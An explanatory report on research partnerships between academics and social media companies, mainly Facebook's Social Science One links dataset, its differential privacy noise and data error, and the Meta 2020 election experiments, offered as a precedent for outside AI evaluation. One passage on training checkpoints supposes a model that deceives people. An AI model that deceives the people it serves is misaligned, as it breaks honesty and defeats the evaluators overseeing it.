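# Research partnerships between universities and social media companies as a precedent for AI evaluation

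## Why does outside research on platforms and AI systems need the companies' help?

University researchers have studied social media since the late 2000s, and for most of that time they have relied on the companies they study for data. Some of this work is done through research partnerships, in which a company opens its records to a group of academics, or runs an experiment on its own service with them, and the academics publish the results. The best-known partnerships involve Facebook and Instagram, both owned by Meta, and most of them deal with elections. Researchers in AI evaluation, who test AI systems for dangerous abilities or unreliable behaviour, now depend in much the same way on developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and can learn from the social media researchers' experience.

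Outside researchers need the companies' help to study questions about effects, such as whether Facebook's ranking of posts makes people angrier at the other party, because much of the evidence is on the company's servers. They can do plenty of other research without help, since anyone can read public posts or put questions to a chatbot.

### What only the company holds

Exposure data are records of what a platform showed its users. Comments and shares are often public, but only the company has a record of the posts someone read and scrolled past. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, point out that platforms have given researchers some view of what people share but very little of what they see. They think this has pushed research towards user behaviour and away from platform design.

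Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, measured part of what is missing from the tools that Meta and TikTok offer to researchers. They ran two fake accounts, one on Instagram around the 2024 US election and one on TikTok around the 2025 German election. They recorded everything the two feeds recommended, more than 4,000 posts in over 200 hours of swiping, and then looked for the same posts in the research tools. Up to about half of the posts were missing. For a single Instagram post, Meta's tool offered 100 of the 236 pieces of data that the browser had received. Some of the loss may have innocent causes. Bekavac and Mayer queried Meta's tool months after recording the feed, when users could have deleted posts, and they had no common identifier to match by. Both companies have also changed their rules since. But even a perfect match would only describe the feeds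 of two fake accounts, and only Meta knows what Instagram showed to actual voters.

The company is also the only party that can experiment on a live feed. Suppose that heavy readers of angry posts are angry people. They may seek such posts out, or the ranking algorithm may have shown them more, and Lazer, Pentland and colleagues (2020) warn that platform data mix the two. The clean way to separate them is to change the ranking for a random group of users, leave it alone for everyone else and compare the groups, which takes the company's engineers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues think scientists overrate such experiments, because observational data can also establish causes and a test of a few weeks can miss harm that builds up over years. That is a fair objection, but an observational study of the feed itself will usually need data on what users were shown, so the researcher still needs the company's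 help.

Outside researchers also need the company to tell them how the system works. Platforms change their design and record-keeping to suit the business, so a sudden drop in shares may mean that people lost interest or that the company moved the share button. King and Persily (2019) argue in *A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* that sound inference requires the full chain of evidence from the world to the data, parts of which are proprietary information about the firm's policies, procedures and platforms.

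AI evaluators are in a slightly better position than outside researchers studying social media. With only an account, they can send a chatbot a thousand prompts, vary one word and compare the answers, which is closer to a controlled experiment than most of what outsiders could do on Facebook. But they can't see how other people use the system. The developer holds that information in its usage logs, the stored conversations between people and the model. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of the role-play service Character.AI, had no access to these logs because the company offered researchers no data service. The study relied instead on what users wrote on Reddit and on chatbots open to people without an account, and it cautions that its results do not generalise to all users of such services.

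A developer also holds unreleased models and training checkpoints, the copies of a model that it saves at intervals during training. Without checkpoints, an outsider can find that a model deceives people but has little chance of finding out when in training it began to. Outsiders also need records of internal use because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) stresses, a model can cause harm without ever reaching the public. Tests of public products will not catch that harm, yet the paper finds that most outside assessment still relies on public information and public products.

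### The levels of access

Between the public website and an employee's desk lie several levels of access, and the word "access" can mean any of them.

The lowest level of access is the public interface, the site or app as any user sees it. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's AI search, used this access. Reddit has no research service for its AI answers, so the researchers submitted queries through the public page at a limited rate and recorded each answer with its sources.

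An API, or application programming interface, lets outside software query a company's data or its AI model. For example, a researcher's program requests a Facebook page's posts and receives them as structured data, so the researcher doesn't have to scroll through the page. Bernhard Rieder of the University of Amsterdam developed Netvizz, a tool that many academics used to collect Facebook data this way. The company decides what its API returns and can switch it off.

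A clean room is a closed computing environment, usually on servers the company chooses, where researchers may analyse data but not take it away. The Meta Content Library is the most prominent example, according to Bruns and Vodden, two media researchers at Queensland University of Technology. Its users log in remotely, write code in Python or R to analyse the data, and can take out little more than aggregate results. The newer version of the environment deletes all retrieved data from the working directory on the first of each month, which makes it hard to follow anything over time. Bruns and Vodden add that clean rooms in effect shut out scholars who cannot code, and that nobody can combine data from two companies' clean rooms.

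Raw data are individual-level records that researchers can analyse themselves, as opposed to totals or results that a company hands over. In 2006 the internet company AOL published the search records of many of its customers, with numbers in place of names. Reporters soon identified one of the customers. Lazer, Pentland and colleagues (2009) call the episode a debacle in *Life in the network*, and few companies have wanted to repeat it. A clean room can also hold raw data, which lets researchers work on individual records without owning a copy.

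In a joint experiment, the company changes its live service for some users as part of a study with academics. Facebook and researchers at Cornell University did this for their 2014 study of "emotional contagion", the spread of moods between people. They manipulated the news feeds of nearly 700,000 people without seeking informed consent. In *After the 'APIcalypse'*, Bruns dates much of the souring of relations between Facebook and academics to the outcry that followed.

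An outsider with staff-like access can reach roughly the same data, documents and colleagues as an employee. King and Persily founded Social Science One, a partnership with Facebook, in 2018. Its design reserved staff-like access for a few senior scholars, who signed confidentiality agreements and gave up the right to publish from what they saw without the company's approval. Giving up that right in exchange for access is typical. King and Persily describe a standoff in which companies share information with consultants and employees, who may not publish freely, but not with outside academics, who may.

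*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access to an AI model. Black-box access means sending queries and reading outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access lets evaluators examine the model's internal computations in full. Any access beyond the public product usually requires a contract that the developer writes case by case and the public rarely sees.

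### Reasons to share and reasons to refuse

The company under study has a conflict of interest because it controls the evidence about itself, and a finding of harm may lead to regulation that costs it money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the situation to a world in which only oil companies held data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. A company can bias the record without falsifying anything, by agreeing to some questions and not others or by picking researchers whose methods tend to find little harm.

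Pre-registration is a standard guard against slanted analysis. Scientists publish a dated record of their hypotheses and analysis plan before they know the results, so readers can see whether they later changed them. This works less well in research on platforms and AI systems, because company staff can try out study designs in private before anyone writes the plan.

Companies do have reasons to share data. Research can improve their products, and outside academics have a credibility that in-house scientists lack. Bruns recalls that in the early years, platforms pointed to scholarly work to show that they carried more than "pointless babble". But as Lazer and colleagues described in 2020, a government agency holds data in trust for the public and gains from being open about it, while a company's shareholders see data as a proprietary asset and, for the most part, see little benefit in accountability.

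Companies have some good reasons to refuse researchers access. Users never agreed to have strangers read their messages, and removing names does not reliably protect them. In 2008 the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, took genetic databases offline after researchers showed that individuals might be identifiable even though the data contained only overall frequencies. Data protection law, above all the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, restricts what a company may pass on. Companies may also refuse because of pending lawsuits or to protect trade secrets, which access to an AI model can itself reveal. Outsiders have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from next-word probabilities alone. Brundage and colleagues, who want far deeper outside scrutiny, accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately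 confidential.

Once a dataset leaves through an API, the company can no longer control where it goes. Bruns and Vodden call that worry valid but say platforms have exaggerated it, since real harm from academics sharing data with each other is exceptionally rare. King and Persily would match the safeguards to the sensitivity of the data, from open release for harmless totals to a monitored room on company premises for the most private records. On that view, privacy mostly affects how much access researchers should get and is seldom a reason to refuse it entirely.

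### From open APIs to partnerships

In 2009, Lazer and colleagues warned that computational social science, the study of society through large digital datasets, could become the near-exclusive property of companies and government agencies. Or it could produce "a privileged set of academic researchers presiding over private data", whose papers nobody else could criticise or repeat. In a manuscript version, they called this second outcome the "Dead Sea Scrolls" model, after the ancient texts that a small circle of editors kept largely to themselves for decades. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) quote the warning in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* and think it has largely come true. Among 1,210 researchers with social media papers in leading journals, the top tenth accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration they could trace. That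 looks like a privileged set, although the figure counts ties to companies and not access to datasets.

The 2009 article also predicted that a single dramatic breach of privacy could bring rules that would stop the field from developing. For some years this did not happen. Platforms opened their APIs from about 2010, and *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) calls what followed a "golden age" of data access. One Australian project tracked the public activity of all 3.7 million Twitter accounts in the country. But the companies had built these APIs mainly for app developers and tolerated research as a by-product.

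The Cambridge Analytica breach came through the same channel. In 2013 the data firm became interested in research suggesting that people's Facebook likes could predict their personality. It worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge who had a personality-quiz app on Facebook. The first version of Facebook's Graph API gave such apps data on their users and on those users' friends, even if the friends had never used the app. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end the collection of friends' data, but it gave existing apps another year. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Kogan's app told users it would not download identifiable information, then collected their Facebook IDs. By the FTC's count, at most 270,000 American users gave the app access to data on 50 to 65 million friends. *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access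 on Facebook*, by Facebook's chief technology officer (Schroepfer, 2018), put the number of people affected at up to 87 million. Cambridge Analytica matched personality scores based on the data with voter records and used them to target political advertising. The extra year for existing apps was one part of the FTC's $5 billion case against Facebook (FTC, 2019).

*The Guardian* broke the story on 17 March 2018. On 4 April Facebook immediately restricted its APIs for events, groups and pages, and shut Instagram's almost four months ahead of schedule. Any app had been able to read the posts on any public page, but now each app needed Facebook's approval, which Netvizz failed to get. By the FTC's dates, the route Kogan used had closed about three years earlier, so the new restrictions mostly affected other people. Bruns suspects that the platforms used the scandal to frustrate their critics.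 Facebook gave privacy reasons for its changes, and some were sound, such as those for hiding the names of group members. *Academics call on Facebook to make data more widely available for research*, in The Conversation, reports that Bruns himself called the aim of protecting user data "perfectly appropriate". The motive is hard for outsiders to establish. Later closures also had a commercial side. Twitter ended free access in 2023 and asked up to $5,000 a month for a million tweets, Reddit imposed similar restrictions, and Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. Mimizuka and colleagues connect these restrictions with the new value of users' posts as training data for AI models.

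Once open access had ended, academics who wanted Facebook data in 2018 had to ask the company for it. Facebook also had a reason to work with academics, because few people still believed its own assurances about elections. King and Persily worked out their partnership model within days of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. They admitted that it was "a scandal for academia as well", since a researcher had helped to cause it, and argued that without new institutions only the firms would see the data on some of society's most pressing problems.

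Other scholars distrusted the remedy from the start. In an open letter of 25 April 2018, *Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, Bruns (2018) and his co-signatories objected that a hand-picked, mostly American group would set the research agenda and that the focus on elections left out most of Facebook's effects on society. They recalled that Twitter had chosen six projects from more than 1,300 applications for the data grants it offered in 2013. They asked for an API built for research and open to any university scholar whose work an ethics board supervised, but Facebook went ahead with the partnership.

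## Why did Social Science One wait almost two years for Facebook's data?

Social Science One waited mainly because its agreements let Facebook's lawyers decide what the company could legally release, and the academics could do little except complain in public. Facebook also had no secure system for sharing data on this scale when it promised the data, so it had to build one.

### How the founders designed the partnership

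King and Persily tried to get around the standoff over access and publication by using two groups of academics. Senior scholars sat on a commission and had access similar to that of Facebook's staff. The commission obtained data from Facebook for the second group, independent academics who were free to publish.

The commission existed because outsiders can't tell whether a company's dataset is complete. Its inner members could ask about any Facebook product, policy or record, and they were supposed to vouch for the data to other academics. They also made the final decision on every research proposal, which let them steer researchers away from secret litigation or unreleased products without saying why. If Facebook held back something it had agreed to provide, the commission had to tell the public and didn't need the company's permission.

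Eight foundations funded the grants so that researchers would not depend on Facebook for money. The foundations' politics varied widely, and they pooled their money so that nobody could dismiss a study as the work of one donor. They had no formal say over who received a grant. The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, organised the peer review and paid the grants to universities, which kept Facebook from picking researchers it expected to be friendly. Facebook also had no right to approve results before publication, so it could not suppress findings it disliked.

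These rules protected a study from interference once it had data, but did much less to ensure that the data arrived. According to Social Science One, under the agreements the academics decided which datasets would be useful and ethical, and Facebook's legal team decided what privacy law allowed the company to do. Facebook also had some influence over the academic side. It appointed the first co-chairs together with the foundations, and its description of the research made the focus "entirely prospective", meaning future elections. The dataset begins in January 2017, two months after the US election that caused most of the controversy.

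### From two months to twenty

Facebook announced the partnership on 9 April 2018, and Social Science One launched publicly on 11 July with a call for proposals. The first dataset was to cover web links (URLs) that people had shared on Facebook. The founders thought the dataset would take about two months.

In *Dear Differential Privacy, Put Up or Shut Up* (2020), the privacy researcher Paul Francis compared the July description with what researchers received. According to Francis, Facebook had offered exact weekly counts of how often people viewed, clicked, liked and shared each link, broken down by users' age, gender, region and estimated political leaning. Academics wrote their proposals with this dataset in mind.

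About half a year after the launch, Social Science One disclosed that Facebook could not yet deliver the full dataset. Researchers would first get a "light" version with information about the links but not about the people who saw them, and the full version would probably follow in the summer of 2019. The founders considered whether the delay was a breach they had to report and decided it wasn't. They said that privacy experts on both sides had found better ways to protect users and that Facebook needed time to build them.

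The first grants came in April 2019. Two Facebook managers, Schrage and Nayak, reported in *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy* that they went to more than 60 researchers from 30 institutions in 11 countries. The winners immediately got access to a library of political ads and to CrowdTangle, Facebook's tool for tracking public posts. They had applied for neither, and the two could replace only part of the missing data. The links dataset was due after a training session in June, and Facebook had by then raised the threshold for including a link, from 20 users to about 100 public shares.

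In August, many teams were still on hold, including those studying the 2018 Italian election and disinformation in Germany, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Said It Would Give Detailed Data To Academics. They’re Still Waiting*. The foundations wrote in a letter, which the Social Science Research Council made public on 27 August, that 83 scholars had only part of the data they had been told to expect and that some could not complete their research. They recommended winding the project down if Facebook did not deliver the rest by 30 September. The Council paused all reviews and promised to pay existing grants in full whatever happened.

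Facebook released the light dataset on 18 September, twelve days before the deadline. Francis contacted the twelve teams with grants. Four replied, and all four were essentially unable to do the research they had proposed. The other eight may have fared better, but the light dataset was not what the funders had asked for, and the funders left the project along with the Council. In a joint statement, Social Science One and Facebook thanked them for their efforts over a "planned one year term", although the funders had said they were stopping because of the missing data.

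In December 2019, Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* said that Facebook had not provided "anything approaching adequate data access". It called the light dataset "extremely limited in scientific value" and expressed doubt that other useful data would follow. The founders had designed the commission to give this kind of public warning, but it came most of a year after they first reported the delay, and the design attached no penalty to it.

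The full dataset arrived soon afterwards. In *Facebook Condor URLs Data Release*, Messing (2020), whose team at Facebook built the dataset, dates the launch to 17 January 2020. The partners announced it on 13 February. The dataset covered 38 million links and held more than 10 trillion numbers. Facebook had added counts of views, clicks and reactions, grouped by age, gender, country and month (Facebook, 2020). The view counts were exposure data, which King and Persily said no internet company had ever provided for academic research.

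| | Promised in July 2018 | Delivered in September 2019 | Delivered in early 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links included | Shared by at least 20 users | About 100 public shares | About 100 public shares |
| Counts | Exact | Noise with a standard deviation of 200 | Noise that depends on the type of action |
| Users | Age, gender, political leaning | No information | Age and gender; political leaning in the US |
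| Time | Weekly | Dates of first post and first fact-check | Monthly |
| Place | State or similar region | Country with the most shares | Country |

In their announcement, King and Persily attributed most of the twenty-month wait to negotiating over Facebook's "increasingly conservative views of privacy and the law", getting different groups inside the company to agree, and waiting for Facebook to build its systems. The engineering was an obstacle because Facebook had to process about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes, of raw data to produce the dataset. But the hardest dispute was over the law, and Facebook settled it by adding noise to the data.

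### What the noise did to the data

Differential privacy is a method that adds calibrated random noise to data so that nobody can infer a single person's actions. The formal definition compares two datasets, D and D′, which are identical except that one of them lacks the actions in need of protection. A method M of publishing results is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

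$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. When ε is small, the published figures would have been almost as likely without those actions, so a reader learns very little about whether anyone took them. The term δ is a small allowance for failure. The privacy expert who writes as Ted, in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, gives the settings for Facebook's dataset. For each type of action, such as liking or sharing, ε is 0.41 and δ is one in 100,000 for 99% of users. Since e to the power 0.41 is about 1.5, removing all of such a user's likes would change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.5, leaving δ aside.

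To reach this standard, Facebook added to each count a random number drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation, σ, determines how much noise there is. For likes, σ is 22, according to *Statistical modeling using svinfer*, Meta's guide to its analysis software. Views need far more noise, because people see many more links than they like. The required σ grows with the square root of the number of actions being hidden, so hiding a hundred times as many actions takes ten times the noise.

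Facebook added the noise to very small cells. Outside the US, each row of the dataset covers one link in one country in one month, for one of seven age groups and one of three gender categories (Meta's *Private environment data tables* lists the columns). A link therefore has 21 rows per country per month, each with its own noise. In the US, Facebook also divided users by political leaning, which makes the cells even smaller.

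In an invented example set in a country outside the US, a link to a newspaper story gets 100,000 likes and a link to a hoax gets 300. All the likes come in the first month and are spread evenly over the 21 groups. The table gives the true number of likes and the range the noise stays within 95% of the time.

| | Newspaper story | Hoax |
|---|---|---|
| One age and gender group, first month | 4,762 ± 43 | 14 ± 43 |
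| All groups, first month | 100,000 ± 198 | 300 ± 198 |
| All groups, 31 months | 100,000 ± 1,100 | 300 ± 1,100 |

The noise hardly matters for the newspaper story, but the hoax's published figure for a single group will be below zero about one time in four. If women over 65 gave the hoax 30 likes and young men gave it 5, the published figures would still show more likes from the young men about one time in five.

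The last row of the table is worse because the dataset has a row for every later month, even if nobody saw the link that month, and each empty row adds noise. Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* therefore recommends using only the months soon after a link first appeared. It also points out that a sum with a lot of noise can still be informative, because the true value grows too. That is true of the newspaper story, but the hoax gains only noise after the first month.

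Researchers can still learn about rarely shared links if they pool enough of them. With 10,000 hoaxes like this one, a single age and gender group would account for about 143,000 likes, give or take 4,300, which is precise enough to answer questions such as whether older people like hoaxes more than younger people do. With 50 hoaxes, the group's total would be 714, give or take 305. A disinformation campaign before an election may well consist of a few dozen links, and researchers will often want to know which of them spread and among whom, but the noise destroys most of the evidence they would need.

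The noise also biases statistical analysis. Suppose a researcher uses regression to estimate how many extra shares go with each extra like. If the true number of likes varies between rows with standard deviation s, the noise shrinks the estimate to s²/(s² + σ²) of its true size on average. When s and σ are both 22, that is half. In more complicated models, the noise can exaggerate an effect or reverse its sign. Researchers can correct for this because Facebook disclosed σ, and Evans and King (2022) worked out how in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*. The correction increases the margin of error. Facebook built the method into its software, but Meta's guide lists only linear and logistic regression, without categories, squared terms or interactions between variables, and much of ordinary social science uses at least one of those three features.

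Researchers have adapted by studying popular material. In *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook*, Fraxanet, Germano and colleagues (2024) followed four years of American news reading. They found two periods in which liberals' and conservatives' news reading diverged further and news quality fell, and they linked these shifts to changes in Facebook's feed. They started from the top 1% of web domains because less popular ones would have added too much noise. Those domains accounted for over 77% of all link views in the US data, so this restriction excludes little from a study of mainstream news, though it would exclude nearly everything from a study of obscure sites.

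The 100-share threshold also made false stories overrepresented in the dataset, because among links that people view, false stories are more likely than others to be shared publicly. In an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) compared the dataset with a representative panel of web users. In December 2018, fake news made up 2.5% of clicks from Facebook in the panel and 7% in the dataset. Correcting for noise can't fix this bias, because links below the threshold aren't in the data.

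### Did Facebook use privacy as an excuse?

Some people close to the project suspected that Facebook was protecting itself. A source with knowledge of the discussions told BuzzFeed News that the company had pulled back because it feared "opening a Pandora's box". Critics could also point to CrowdTangle, where the same researchers could see the number of reactions to a public post without any noise. If showing likes there was harmless, it is hard to see why a total for a whole age group needed protection. The argument is weaker for views and clicks, which CrowdTangle did not cover and which people do not expect anyone to see.

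Francis made the more technical objection that the dataset promised in July 2018 was already safe enough. It contained no names, and it grouped people by state, whereas a census publishes figures for areas with a few thousand inhabitants. Facebook could have removed or merged any group too small to be safe. The researchers would also have worked on Facebook's own system, so the data would never have left the company. Francis had warned King in July 2018 that differential privacy was unlikely to work. Francis had an interest in the argument as a co-founder of Aircloak, a company with a rival method of making data anonymous. But both co-chairs agreed that the project should stop using differential privacy, and King and Persily later wrote that they had expected grouped data, vetted researchers and audits to be sufficient.

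Facebook's lawyers sometimes took the position that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and the company's settlement with the FTC barred researchers from analysing individual-level data, even with the names removed. King and Persily disagreed, citing guidance from the EU's data protection supervisor that they thought supported a more permissive reading. But they accepted that Facebook had paid a five-billion-dollar fine and would be liable if their reading was wrong. Facebook's lawyers accepted differential privacy, which King and Persily called "a technological solution to a political problem", because regulators seemed to accept it.

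Facebook had reason to expect trouble over privacy. On 12 July 2018, one day after the launch, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, demanded that the project stop pending an independent investigation of its privacy protections. It argued that sharing the data would violate Facebook's 2011 agreement with the FTC. Francis thinks the group confused anonymous totals with personal data, but finds it understandable that Facebook turned to a method with a reputation for guaranteed privacy.

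Facebook told BuzzFeed News that it had cut some of the promised data for privacy, security and regulatory reasons, and that it had close to 20 employees working on the project. Joshua Tucker of New York University, whose team was among those waiting, did not believe Facebook was "stalling for the sake of stalling".

The available evidence doesn't settle whether Facebook feared regulators or embarrassing results, since either fear could have led it to delay and cut the data. Facebook assigned staff to the project, processed an exabyte of data and released view counts, which makes pure obstruction unlikely. The effect on researchers was much the same in either case, because Facebook alone decided how much legal risk to take. It bore all of that risk, while most of the benefit of sharing went to others, so caution was the obvious choice. King and Persily concluded that the law had to change.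 They asked the European Commission and the FTC for clear legal protection for research on social media data and for rules requiring companies to share it.

Facebook kept its other promises. Social Science One's founders reported in February 2020 that the company had played no part in approving researchers and had not asked to approve any findings.

### The missing half of American users

In August 2021 Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino noticed that the dataset did not match Facebook's public report on its most widely viewed content, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021). On 10 September Facebook admitted to the researchers that the US data were wrong, and apologised. *The Washington Post*, quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, reported that Facebook had left out American users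 with no detectable political leaning, roughly half of its users in the country. In *The New York Times*, Alba's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the data covered only people who had engaged with political pages enough to make their leanings clear.

The company blamed a "technical error" and warned that the repair could take weeks, Engadget reported. Data from other countries were not affected.

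By then researchers had been using the dataset for about nineteen months. The commission was supposed to vouch for the data, and its inner members had been promised complete access, but it was Giglietto, an outside user, who found the mistake. He could detect it because Facebook had published a second set of figures. Before that, academics had little to check the dataset against, since only Facebook knew what Americans had seen.

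King told the *Post* that at least 110 researchers had received the flawed data and that dozens of papers relied on it. Nobody could tell which results were wrong until Facebook supplied a corrected version. Two teams that repeated their work have described in detail how the errors affected their results.

Guess, Aslett and colleagues (2021), in *Cracking Open the News Feed*, calculated that the flawed data contained 77.3% of the shares of news links but only 59.1% of the views, so the missing people shared a smaller fraction of the news they saw. Estimates from the flawed data of how often Americans share the news they see would have been about 30% too high. Comparisons between credible and non-credible news were less affected, because the flawed data contained 59.4% of the views of credible news and 56.7% of the views of non-credible news, and the two figures for shares were almost identical.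 The team switched to the complete data for its main results.

Allen and colleagues originally found that fake news made up 10% of clicks in the dataset. With the missing users restored, the figure fell to the 7% given above. Their main conclusion, that the 100-share threshold exaggerates fake news, still held, but the exaggeration fell from about fourfold to about threefold. They point out that the error made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence that the error was accidental.

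These two papers held up well, but they may not be typical, because both dealt largely with the quality of news. The missing users were probably less polarised than the rest, so a study of how divided Facebook's American users are could have been much less accurate. Persily, who had left as co-chair, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises" and said again that governments should force companies to share data. Facebook was already well into its next academic partnership, a study of the 2020 US election whose lead academics King and Persily had recommended.

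## How was the 2020 Meta election study run, and what did it find?

Meta's researchers and 17 outside academics ran the study together on the company's live services. Meta paid most of the costs, and the academics made the final decisions about what they published. Over the weeks or months they lasted, the experiments changed what people saw and did on Facebook and Instagram, sometimes drastically, but had hardly any measurable effect on their political opinions.

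The arrangement grew out of problems with the links dataset. Messing, the dataset's technical lead at Facebook, writes in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that differential privacy soon proved unsuitable for ground-breaking research. He and a colleague, Annie Franco, argued that outside academics should work alongside Facebook's researchers instead. Messing worried that the company's communications and policy staff might interfere with the results, and he wanted pre-registration partly to prevent this. He left Facebook in January 2020, and the company announced the study that August.

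### Who controlled what

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academics. Both chaired committees at Social Science One, and they chose the other 15 academics, according to Facebook's August 2020 announcement. *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) describes who did the rest of the work.

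| Task | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Paying for recruitment, participants and data collection | Meta |
| Paying for the academics' assistants and teaching relief | Foundations and universities |
| Designing the studies | Both teams, with the final say for the lead academics |
| Changing the feeds and collecting platform data | Meta |
| Surveying participants | NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago |
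| Writing the code that prepared the raw data | Meta, with review and approval by the academics |
| Analysing the data | Both teams |
| Deciding on the final text | The lead academics |

Meta had publicly agreed not to approve or reject papers based on their findings, but it could still turn down a proposed study for legal, privacy, or feasibility reasons. The company therefore had more power over what the team studied than over which findings the team published.

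The two teams were also less separate than they appear in the table. According to the advertising paper's acknowledgements, the academics wrote it with feedback from Meta. But three of the six writers in its list of contributions worked for Meta, as did all six people who coordinated the experiment and collected the platform data.

Several safeguards were meant to make up for this closeness:

- Meta paid neither the academics nor their universities for taking part.
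- The team pre-registered every paper.
- Each paper had lead academic authors with final control over its content.
- Participants in the experiments gave informed consent, and NORC's ethics board approved the project.
- An outside observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, watched the work and reported on it. He later called the arrangement "independence by permission".

The rule about pay covered only this project. In the advertising paper, eight academic authors, including Stroud and Tucker, declared that they had received research funding from Meta. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* that the pre-registered plans would become public when the papers did. Readers can then check a published paper against its plan, but they can't use the plans to find out about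 a study that was never published.

The consent process was clearly better than in the emotional contagion study of 2014. Participants knew that Meta might change their feeds, though not how. The team also borrowed a stopping rule from clinical trials, which would have ended a treatment if it affected people's welfare much more than expected. No treatment triggered the rule.

### Three ways of changing the feed

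In late August and September 2020, Meta invited a random sample of adult American users to join the study through their feeds. On Facebook, 14.6 million people received the invitation to the feed and advertising experiments, about 194,000 consented and about 75,000 completed the first survey. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a control group, whose feeds stayed the same, or to one of several treatments.

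Three of these treatments changed which posts people saw from 24 September to 23 December. Each comparison involved about 23,400 Facebook users, and the chronological feed experiment also covered about 21,400 people on Instagram. The treatments shared a control group, so their results are not fully independent. If that group happened to be unusual, all the comparisons would be slightly off.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior...?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues switched people from the normal feed, which ranks posts by what an algorithm predicts the user will want to see, to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. People spent about a fifth less time on Facebook. A larger share of what they saw was political, and the share from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil posts became rarer. Messing points out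 that the chronological feed also showed people more political content from sources on their own side, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the algorithm were steering people toward like-minded sources. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* covers this experiment and the others.

None of this measurably changed how polarised people were or how much they knew about politics. The result is a little hard to interpret because people on the new feed saw both a different mix of posts and fewer posts overall. But it does show what would happen to users' opinions in the short run if they got the chronological feed that many critics have asked for.

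The same team also removed every reshared post from people's feeds, since resharing is how posts go viral. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), a summary from IDDP, a research institute at George Washington University, reports that people saw much less content from untrustworthy sources. They also saw less political news of every kind, clicked on fewer partisan stories and ended up knowing less about current events. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. The team was unsure whether the loss of knowledge would hold for all Facebook users. If it does, a platform that suppresses reshares to fight misinformation will also leave its users less informed.

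*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) describes the third treatment, which tested the idea of the echo chamber. A source, which can be a friend, page or group, is like-minded if Meta's software predicts that it has the same political leaning as the user. Such sources provided about half of what the median American user saw, and sources from the other side provided about 15%. Most of these posts were not about politics. For 23,377 users, the treatment reduced what they saw from like-minded sources by about a third.

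Participants who were shown less content from like-minded sources saw more from the other side and less uncivil language. Their attitudes showed no detectable change on any of eight measures, including dislike of the other party and belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations. Participants compensated to some extent by becoming more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw. Like-minded sources also still supplied over a third of their content, so the experiment tested the effect of reducing such content, not eliminating it.

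### Paying people to leave

The deactivation experiment used a stronger treatment, since it took away the whole platform. For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (2024), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. The control group got $25 to stay away for only the first week, so that both groups experienced deactivating. The comparison therefore covers the remaining five weeks.

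On a typical day, 15 to 20% of the deactivation group still used the platform, compared with about 90% of the control group. The estimates below adjust for that use to give the effect of staying off completely. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. For comparison, college graduates scored 0.54 standard deviations higher than other people on knowledge of the news.

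| Outcome | Leaving Facebook | Leaving Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Political participation | −0.167 | −0.090 |
| Dislike of the other party relative to one's own | −0.031, not significant | −0.030, not significant |
| Polarisation on issues | No significant effect; at most 0.04 either way | No significant effect; at most 0.04 either way |
| Belief that the election was legitimate | No significant effect; at most 0.04 either way | No significant effect; at most 0.04 either way |
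| Turnout | No significant effect; at most about 1.6 percentage points either way | No significant effect; at most about 1.6 percentage points either way |

The fall in participation was mostly in political posts and online petitions, which is unsurprising because these people had just left a platform used for both. People who left Facebook scored 0.098 standard deviations lower on knowledge of recent news, but they may have become slightly better at telling true stories from false ones (0.042, not significant). For example, they were less likely to believe that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast. Facebook seems to supply its users with both news and falsehoods, as the reshares experiment also suggested.

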